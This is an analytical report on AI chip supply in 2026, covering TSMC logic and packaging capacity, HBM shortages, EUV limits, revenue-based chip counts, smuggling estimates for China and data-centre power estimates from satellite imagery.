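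A high share alone is weak evidence of scarcity, however. CoWoS and HBM have few uses outside AI chips, so AI chip designers would use a large share of both even in a glut. Unused capacity would be a better test, but the model cannot separate it from capacity used by designers it leaves out, such as Meta and Huawei. In late 2024, 36% of HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, was unaccounted for. Epoch AI attributes much of it to Chinese companies stockpiling before the controls began. Samsung alone may have sent them $1.3 to $1.7 billion of HBM in December.

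Suppliers' statements strengthen the case for scarcity. SK Hynix and Micron said they had sold all their HBM for 2025, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said CoWoS was sold out into 2026.

The 12% for logic also combines several manufacturing processes. One process could be at full capacity while another had spare capacity, and this became important in 2026.

### Everyone moves to N3

In 2026 the main accelerator families moved to TSMC's N3 processes. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 series all use N3. Nvidia's Vera CPU and many of the networking chips that connect accelerators use it too. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

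These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because that figure includes older processes and excludes CPUs and networking chips. The shares do show that AI companies are running out of other customers to outbid. Phone makers were due to receive 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC used a quarter of those for AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided there was enough memory and packaging. In the same forecast, all non-AI customers together would have only 14% of N3 in 2027.

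TSMC itself has little spare capacity. Its N3 lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

### The memory shortage

HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, but needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. A memory maker therefore gives up three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it makes. Based on Chiam and colleagues' figures, HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026 measured in bits, or roughly a quarter of the industry's wafers at three to four times the area per bit.

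Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS. These increases drew supply away from AI chips. Memory makers had already agreed HBM prices in contracts, so ordinary memory became about as profitable as HBM, or more so. Chiam and colleagues think buyers would have to pay more for additional HBM, and that the 2027 contracts will reflect this.

If shipments of consumer devices such as phones and computers fell by 10%, the wafers freed would yield only 8% to 11% more HBM. The memory saved would equal about a third of 2026 HBM demand in bits, but HBM needs more wafer area per bit.

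Speed requirements reduce supply further. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to carry about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, which memory makers found hard to achieve at good yields. Rubin's listed bandwidth later fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, and the lower figure implies about 9.4 gigabits per second per connection. Nvidia may have accepted slower memory to get more of it.

The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers gain when customers believe this, because those customers are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. But the memory makers' investment plans also suggest a long shortage, because new memory factories take years to build.

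### Which input is tightest now?

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, and logic as the main bottleneck. In May CNAS similarly ranked logic and memory as tighter than packaging. But in June the energy research firm Enverus still called packaging the main near-term bottleneck, according to EnergyNow (2026). Flora Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July while discussing competition from Intel.

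These views are partly compatible because N3 wafer production and packaging can both be full at once. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to make, since extra packaging would be useless without them. Customers also differ in what they have reserved. Analysts cut their forecasts of Google's 2026 TPU production from 4 million to 3 million, reportedly because Google could not get enough CoWoS packaging, although CNAS ranks packaging below logic as a constraint for the industry as a whole.

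Google had also asked for more capacity late. According to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Even 3 million TPUs now looks hard to reach, because Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters add up to about 1.7 million, so Google would need another 1.3 million in the fourth. Chips that have been built but not delivered, or that Google buys through MediaTek instead of Broadcom, could explain part of the gap.

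In one of the most recent reports, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) says that CoWoS, N3 and the newer 2-nanometre process were all in short supply in the September quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC said in October that demand for CoWoS remained strong. TSMC also said that higher component prices were still hurting consumer electronics, which suggests that the memory shortage had not ended.

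Packaging is the easiest of the three to relieve, because companies other than TSMC can do some of it. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a November forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES that ASE and Amkor would package 466,000 wafers with similar technologies in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Much of that work is for server CPUs, which leaves more of TSMC's lines free for accelerators. N3 logic has no comparable alternative, so at the end of 2026 logic and memory are probably the tighter limits for the industry, even if packaging is the limit for some companies.

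### 106,000 or 130,000 wafers a month?

Outside estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 differ by more than a fifth. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites TrendForce for a figure of over 106,000 wafers a month. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives over 130,000, from the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gives 130,000, but as the year-end rate. For 2027, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives a reported figure of at least 200,000 wafers.

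| Source | Published | 2026 (wafers a month) | Later | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | – | End of year |
| Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce | October | Over 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 | Not stated |
| Asianet Newsable, citing China Times | October | Over 130,000 | 200,000 in 2027 | Not stated |
| AsiaAI.FYI, citing TechNews | September | 130,000 | 260,000 by 2028 | End of year |
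| Chen | July | – | At least 200,000 in 2027 | Not stated |
| 聯合新聞網, citing DIGITIMES | November | – | 180,000 in 2027 | Average demand |

The most likely reason the two 2026 figures differ is that one is an average and the other is a year-end rate. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, the average would be 100,000, close to TrendForce's figure.

The 2027 figures are also consistent. Growth from 130,000 to 227,000 would give an average of about 179,000, almost exactly the demand DIGITIMES expects. If TSMC reached only 200,000, the average would be 165,000, about 8% below that demand. But TrendForce's figure is the lower of the two for 2026 and the higher for 2027, so TrendForce may have switched from an average to a year-end target. The estimates, none of which comes from TSMC, may also differ in whether they include work sent to other packaging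 companies.

The choice strongly affects forecasts. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package about 22 million accelerators in 2027 from 2.2 million wafers, or roughly 10 per wafer. At that rate, a difference of 24,000 wafers a month equals about 240,000 accelerators a month. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2026 looks low beside the newer reports, so a model that used it would underestimate supply and make packaging look tighter than it is.

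### Why factories cannot catch up quickly

Demand can rise within months, but a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. TSMC cannot install more machines until it has clean-room space for them. It normally stops expanding a process once the process reaches its planned capacity, but it has made an exception for N3. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that one new N3 factory in Tainan will start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028.

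A second factory in Arizona is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. Focus Taiwan describes it as a 2-nanometre factory, but in the call transcript Wei lists it as part of the N3 expansion, along with a factory in Japan due in 2028. Until these open, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to N3 and trying to get more wafers from its existing lines.

Packaging lines are simpler, but their equipment is scarce too. Chen reported in July that delivery took at least seven to nine months. By then TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware. Wei said in June that equipment makers blame shortages of their own components (Lisa Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Newer chips also occupy test equipment for longer. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could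 take up to seven times as long.

To ease the 2026 shortage, chipmakers would have had to fund new factories in 2023 and 2024. But TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in each of those years than in 2022, although the AI boom had already begun. Memory makers were losing money at the time. TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, and it plans to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026.

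The companies had reasons to be cautious. During the shortages that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed, often from several suppliers, to be sure of getting enough. A company that needs 100 wafers but expects to receive only two-thirds of its order might order 150, then cancel the extra 50 once supply improves. A factory built to supply all 150 would then be partly idle. Memory makers have been through many such cycles, which helped reduce the industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three.

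Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. TSMC now sends its own staff to check construction and power supply at US data centres, and they have reported good progress. TSMC also favours customers with steadier demand. According to Patel, it is keener to provide capacity for Amazon's CPUs than for its Trainium chips. Nvidia got around this caution by committing early to orders it could not cancel, which partly explains why it has more N3 capacity than its rivals.

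### Do EUV machines set the next ceiling?

Dylan Patel argued in March 2026 that EUV machines would become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. Both advanced logic and memory need them, only ASML makes them, and its suppliers cannot expand quickly. His calculation starts with the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre full of Rubin GPUs:

1. The chips require about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
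2. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring this to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt of chips a year therefore needs about 3.5 machines.
4. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. If ASML makes 70 in 2026 and gradually increases to 100 in 2030, they will have about 700.
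5. If all 700 made AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

ASML's plans have since changed. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. The table applies Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt to different assumptions, starting from 275 machines, and its last row is hypothetical.

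| Assumption | Machines by end of 2030 | Maximum AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 GW |
| ASML's plan, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 216 GW |
| ASML's plan, then continued growth of 30% a year | 864 | 247 GW |
| 110 a year from 2028, with machines made from 2026 on 50% faster | 755 | 284 GW |

ASML's expansion raises the ceiling only modestly, because the machines already installed account for much of the total. Faster machines could raise it more. Patel left them out for simplicity, though he noted that the machines' capabilities had more than doubled since early models. The ceiling could also be lower, because newer chips may need more EUV passes per wafer and machines delivered late in 2030 would contribute little that year.

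The assumption that all the machines make AI chips has a much larger effect. Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030. At 30%, Patel's 200 gigawatts would fall to 60 gigawatts a year. Enverus forecasts only 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35, so Enverus and Patel must also differ on how many passes a gigawatt takes or how many machines will be running.

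EUV machines may become scarce sooner than Patel expected, at least for TSMC. Lapedus (2026) reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that the investment bank TD Cowen estimated TSMC would get 38 of the 88 machines ASML makes in 2027 but could use about 45. ASML has nearly sold out its 2027 production and has many orders for 2028.

ASML is also speeding up production without new factories. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time each machine spends in its clean rooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. It could then build around 40% more machines in the same space, as long as suppliers such as the lens maker Zeiss kept up. Customers have begun making down payments, which reduces the risk that they will cancel.

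Chipmakers could also make accelerators on older 7-nanometre lines, which can work without EUV. Patel accepts that this might happen if computing power became valuable enough. He expects the performance gap between these chips and newer ones to be larger than the difference in their peak speeds, because a model would have to be split across more of the 7-nanometre chips, and moving data between them would take extra time.

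Patel's argument therefore supports a limit on the pace of growth better than it supports a fixed limit of 200 gigawatts. The 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data centre and its chips. Buyers could pay far more for the machines, but Zeiss and ASML's other specialised suppliers would still need years to train staff and expand.

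## Sales, purchase commitments, prices and customs records

Company accounts are the main evidence of how many accelerators the industry has sold, and customs records help show where the chips went.

### One quarter at Nvidia

Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but did not report how many chips it sold. The steps below apply the approach in Epoch AI's *Methodology* to that quarter.

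1. **Revenue from chips.** Networking equipment has made up 15% to 20% of data centre revenue in recent years, and Epoch AI assumes that 1% to 5% of the rest comes from software and cloud services. That leaves $82 to $91 billion, with a midpoint of about $86 billion.
2. **Product mix.** The new Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If chips made up the same four-fifths of that as of the total, Rubin GPUs account for $16 billion. The calculation treats the other $70 billion as GB300 sales, although some came from older GPUs and from CPUs sold separately.
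3. **Price.** Epoch AI puts the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. Its methodology has no price for Rubin, so this example assumes $45,000 to $70,000.
4. **Computing power.** A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and a Rubin as 8.8.

| | GB300 | Rubin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $70 billion | $16 billion | $86 billion |
| Middle price | $43,000 | $56,000 | – |
| Chips | 1.62 million | 0.29 million | 1.9 million |
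| H100-equivalents | 4.1 million | 2.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Range due to price | 3.6–4.7 million | 2.0–3.1 million | 5.6–7.8 million |

The range for the total assumes that both prices are wrong in the same direction. Uncertainty about networking and software adds about 5% either way.

An error in the product mix affects the estimate of computing power much more than the estimate of chip count. In this example, Rubin makes up 15% of the chips but 38% of the computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. If $5 billion of the revenue attributed to GB300 came from Rubin instead, the chip count would fall by about 1% and computing power would rise by 7%.

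At 1.9 million chips a quarter, Nvidia would sell 7.6 million in a year. Jacobs reports in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* that the broker Fubon estimates 8.2 million for 2026. Nvidia's revenue was lower earlier in the year, so the real gap is somewhat wider. Fubon may assume lower prices or count cheaper models.

### Checking the estimates against disclosures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed cumulative shipments through October 2025, giving outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Outside China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells. Huang's own figure for Blackwell was 6 million because he counted dies, and each package contains two. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

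The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 it fixed a software bug that had made its prices too high. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to its earlier level. The Blackwell count, which is about 15% too low, is a fairer test of the model.

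Errors can be much larger for companies that disclose less. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large campuses held about a million, then scaled up using rough guesses about how many were elsewhere. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate had been about 1.8 times that number, and it cut the estimate to match.

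To estimate how many TPUs Google bought, Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's revenue and derives a price per chip from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a TPU v7 costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin implies a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin about $14,300, so the same revenue could account for 43% more chips at the lower margin. The estimates also depend on the mix of TPU generations. In January 2026, Epoch AI assumed faster changeovers between generations, which raised its chip count by 5% and its estimate of the chips' computing power by 36%.

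AMD's accounts combine GPU and server CPU revenue, so Epoch AI estimates AMD's GPU revenue in the third quarter of 2025 as a range, between $1.7 and $2.4 billion. The Chinese company Cambricon is unusual in publishing unit sales, and it reported 117,436 units for 2025. Epoch AI subtracts from that total about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centres.

| Designer | Main evidence | Largest uncertainty | Share of computing power sold by end of 2025 |
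|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue | Price | About two-thirds |
| Google and AMD | Revenue of Broadcom and AMD | Google's product mix, AMD's GPU share | About a quarter, mostly Google |
| Amazon | Disclosed Trainium2 count | Number of older chips | About 5% |
| Huawei | Other analysts' counts | Production volume | 3–4% |
| Cambricon | Disclosed unit sales | Speed of the chip | 0.2% |

The shares for Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon are rough calculations from Epoch AI's chip counts and its estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's computing power.

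Google's share has probably grown since then. Based on estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, averaging about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, up from 2.1 a quarter earlier.

Broadcom's accounts allow a rough check. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom accelerators made up 65% to 70% of that, as in earlier years, they brought in about $11 billion. At Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 for a TPU v7, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. The difference could have come from other customers, including OpenAI, whose Jalapeño chip began shipping that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. But Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about two months before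 calendar quarters, and the price of the newest TPU, the 8i, may be quite different.

### Growth since 2023

Computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off, according to Epoch AI. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, gives an older and widely quoted figure of 3.3-fold a year. That figure covers the total stock of chips since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. A forecaster who extends it from today would expect a 36-fold increase over three years, much more than the 16-fold increase that the recent 2.5-fold rate supports.

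Growth may have slowed further during 2026. Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

The October quarter supports the second explanation. In the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $51 billion and two-thirds of Blackwell sales were B300s. The calculation above converts those sales to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so Nvidia's quarterly total grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If the $16 billion spent on Rubin had bought GB300s instead, the total would only have doubled.

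### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia also discloses its supply commitments, the components and manufacturing capacity it has contracted to buy. They rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion on 25 October. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule:

| Nvidia fiscal year (ends in late January) | Purchases due |
|---|---|
| Remainder of 2027 | $69 billion |
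| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The $203 billion is about what Nvidia would need to meet its own forecast for fiscal 2028. Revenue for fiscal 2027 should be $400 to $440 billion, including the $130 billion Nvidia forecasts for the final quarter. For fiscal 2028, Nvidia expects 75% growth and a gross margin of 72% to 73%. Revenue would then be $700 to $770 billion, and the goods sold would cost Nvidia $190 to $215 billion. The forecast therefore does not depend on Nvidia finding large amounts of uncontracted supply, though suppliers could still deliver late.

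Nvidia's purchase commitments more than tripled in six months, but this is weak evidence of how fast output will grow. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. A company that replaces one-year contracts with three-year ones triples its commitments without ordering more memory per year. About $118 billion of Nvidia's total is due after fiscal 2028.

Higher component prices also raise the total value of purchase commitments. Epoch AI puts the usual price of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At $10, a $10 billion contract would supply memory for 3.5 million Rubin GPUs, and at $20, for 1.7 million. Nvidia does not publish its contract prices, but its costs are rising. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January, which would raise its costs from about 25 cents per dollar of sales to about 28.5 cents.

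The timing of purchases is also uncertain. Nvidia is due to buy $69 billion of supplies by late January but expects to sell goods that cost only about $37 billion that quarter. Much of the difference is probably for chips that will ship in fiscal 2028. Some commitments may also include double ordering, as in earlier shortages, although this would be expensive under contracts Nvidia cannot cancel.

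All of Nvidia's commitments total $540 billion. This larger figure adds $32 billion of agreements with cloud companies and up to $118 billion of guarantees. The guarantees include $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio data centre campus that will serve OpenAI. These arrangements help customers pay for data centres but do not secure components, and they make Nvidia's sales weaker evidence of independent demand.

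Broadcom says it has secured enough supply for about $115 billion of AI revenue in 2027, twice the 2026 level. It also says it has "line of sight" to $230 billion in 2028, but does not say it has secured the supply for that revenue.

### Rents for an old chip

In May 2026 CNAS reported, based on data from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier. Accelerators normally lose value quickly, because newer chips do the same work for less. If H100 rental prices had followed the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, they would have fallen by a third each year.

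Epoch AI's middle estimate of the purchase price of an H100 or H200 fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. Rising rental prices therefore probably reflect competition for chips that are already running, not a higher purchase price.

Shortages can raise the cost of renting AI chips before they raise Nvidia's prices. Nvidia has honoured the prices it agreed on existing orders, even as its own costs rose, and plans new pricing for fiscal 2028. A customer who cannot get new chips at those prices can still outbid others to rent an H100 in a data centre. According to CNAS, Meta has said it will keep some older data centres in service longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

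Better models and software have also made an hour on an H100 more valuable than it was in 2023, so renters can pay more for it. If chips were plentiful, cloud companies would still undercut one another, and rents would not stay high.

The rise in rents is good evidence that computing power was scarce in the spring of 2026, but it does little to show that chips were the cause, because a lack of electricity or data centre space would also make working H100s more valuable. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips. Rental prices also cover only part of the market, since the largest users own their chips or rent them on long contracts.

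### From trade codes to chips

The US has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. China's share is about 10%, counting the output of its own chipmakers. These figures come from a database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026 and describes in *AI chips*. The database combines customs records from many countries with data on domestic production.

Customs records list the value of goods by standard code, but AI accelerators have no international code of their own. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two codes as stand-ins, one for processors and controllers and one for servers and related hardware. World imports under the processor code were $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data centre revenue for roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, so most of those processors must have gone into other products, such as phones and PCs.

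Counting only loose chips would also badly understate the US share. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates from US chip use that the country must import around 15% of the world's chips of all kinds. Official records show $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total, probably because most chips enter the country inside finished products.

Analysts therefore need to include servers, remove those without accelerators, and convert the remaining value into chips. The last step depends heavily on which chips they assume. Take $1 billion of imported AI servers:

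| Assumed product | Price | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | $34,000 per GPU | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| GB300 racks, low price | $3 million per rack of 72 | 24,000 | 61,000 |
| GB300 racks, high price | $4 million per rack of 72 | 18,000 | 45,000 |

Analysts and the press reported these prices for whole servers and racks. The same customs entry could represent 29,000 or 61,000 H100-equivalents, so analysts also need to know which products each country was buying at the time.

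Goods that cross several borders can appear more than once in customs records. Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*, and some goods traded with Mexico probably cross the border several times. Analysts have to subtract re-exports to avoid counting the same chips in two countries. Monthly figures are also noisy. In a series compiled by the Federal Reserve (2026), world AI-related imports fell by 17% between January and February 2022, a period that includes the Lunar New Year holiday.

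Even complete customs records would not show who uses the chips, because Chinese companies can rent accelerators in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes this remote access and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million inside China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk got nearly the same total from two separate calculations, one of China's chip supply and one of the computing power its AI models need, but still expects its figure to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

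### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The report estimates the total in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains and from sales inside China.

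Epoch AI collected allegations of chip diversion to China from indictments and press investigations. They cover 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

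Epoch AI then adjusts for chips that may never have reached China and for smuggling that nobody detected. It assumes a detection rate of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. No adjustment matters more:

- At a 10% detection rate, 282,000 H100-equivalents of confirmed smuggling would imply a total of 2.8 million.
- At 25%, the total would be 1.1 million.
- At 80%, it would be about 350,000.

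Epoch AI expects some of the allegations to be false or overstated, so its median for this method is only 530,000. Its report gives the range of detection rates as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers imported without a middleman. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

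The published range comes from averaging the two sets of results. Its lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bounds of the individual methods, 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging justifies a narrower range only if the two methods' errors are largely independent, but some of the same cases appear in both. The true uncertainty is probably wider, especially at the low end.

Earlier estimates don't provide much independent support either. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents builds on a CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from the same CNAS work. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more Blackwells and fewer older chips.

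In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At normal server prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 H100s, or about 80,000 B200s with the computing power of 180,000 H100s. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, which would reduce the number of chips.

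Such gaps can have innocent causes. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made but exports by their first destination, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could create the same mismatch. Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover far less. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 400 H100s.

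Smuggled chips do not add to the world total, because Nvidia has already counted them as sales. Analysts also cannot simply add the estimated 3% to China's 10% share. If the Malaysian servers contained smuggled chips, Chinese customs officers recorded them on arrival, so the import data may already include those chips.

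## Power and data centre records

Companies need buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run the accelerators they buy. Outsiders can look for those buildings in satellite images, permits and power company records, then compare what they find with estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres covered 99 sites in late November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity available to servers and networking equipment. Cooling and other overheads brought the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

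### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI learns of sites from news reports, company announcements and permits, then searches for them in satellite images. An AI data centre has large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and usually a substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper images, which Epoch AI buys.

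The cooling equipment indicates a site's power because almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate capacity from the type of unit, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

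total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Few estimates can be checked so directly. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a chip count, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that value, but it had already tuned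 its model on some of this data. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

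Permits provide some of the missing information. A US operator normally needs an air quality permit for diesel backup generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. Permits also cover buildings that have not been started, and those plans can change. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

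Epoch AI compares sources where it can. It had six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Other analysts may still reach different answers. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, so outsiders cannot easily find the cause of the difference. Epoch AI publishes its method, but without detailed instructions for interpreting the satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

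### From chip power to site power

In Nvidia's reference design for a large cluster, 1,016 H100s need about 1.4 megawatts once the rest of the servers and the network are included. That is 1.96 times the chips' own rating of 700 watts each. Epoch AI then adds 20% for cooling and power distribution:

700 watts × 1.96 × 1.2 ≈ 1,650 watts

Epoch AI rounds this up to 1,700 watts. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts.

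SpaceX has disclosed enough to do a similar calculation for the GB300. One of its clusters has 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. That is 2,000 watts per GPU. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover the other IT equipment. Multiplying the result by a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives the total for the site.

| | H100 (watts) | GB300 (watts) | Rack of 72 GB300s (kilowatts) |
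|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 | 1,400 | 101 |
| With servers and network | 1,370 | 2,280 | 164 |
| With cooling and other overheads | 1,650 | 2,740–3,190 | 197–230 |

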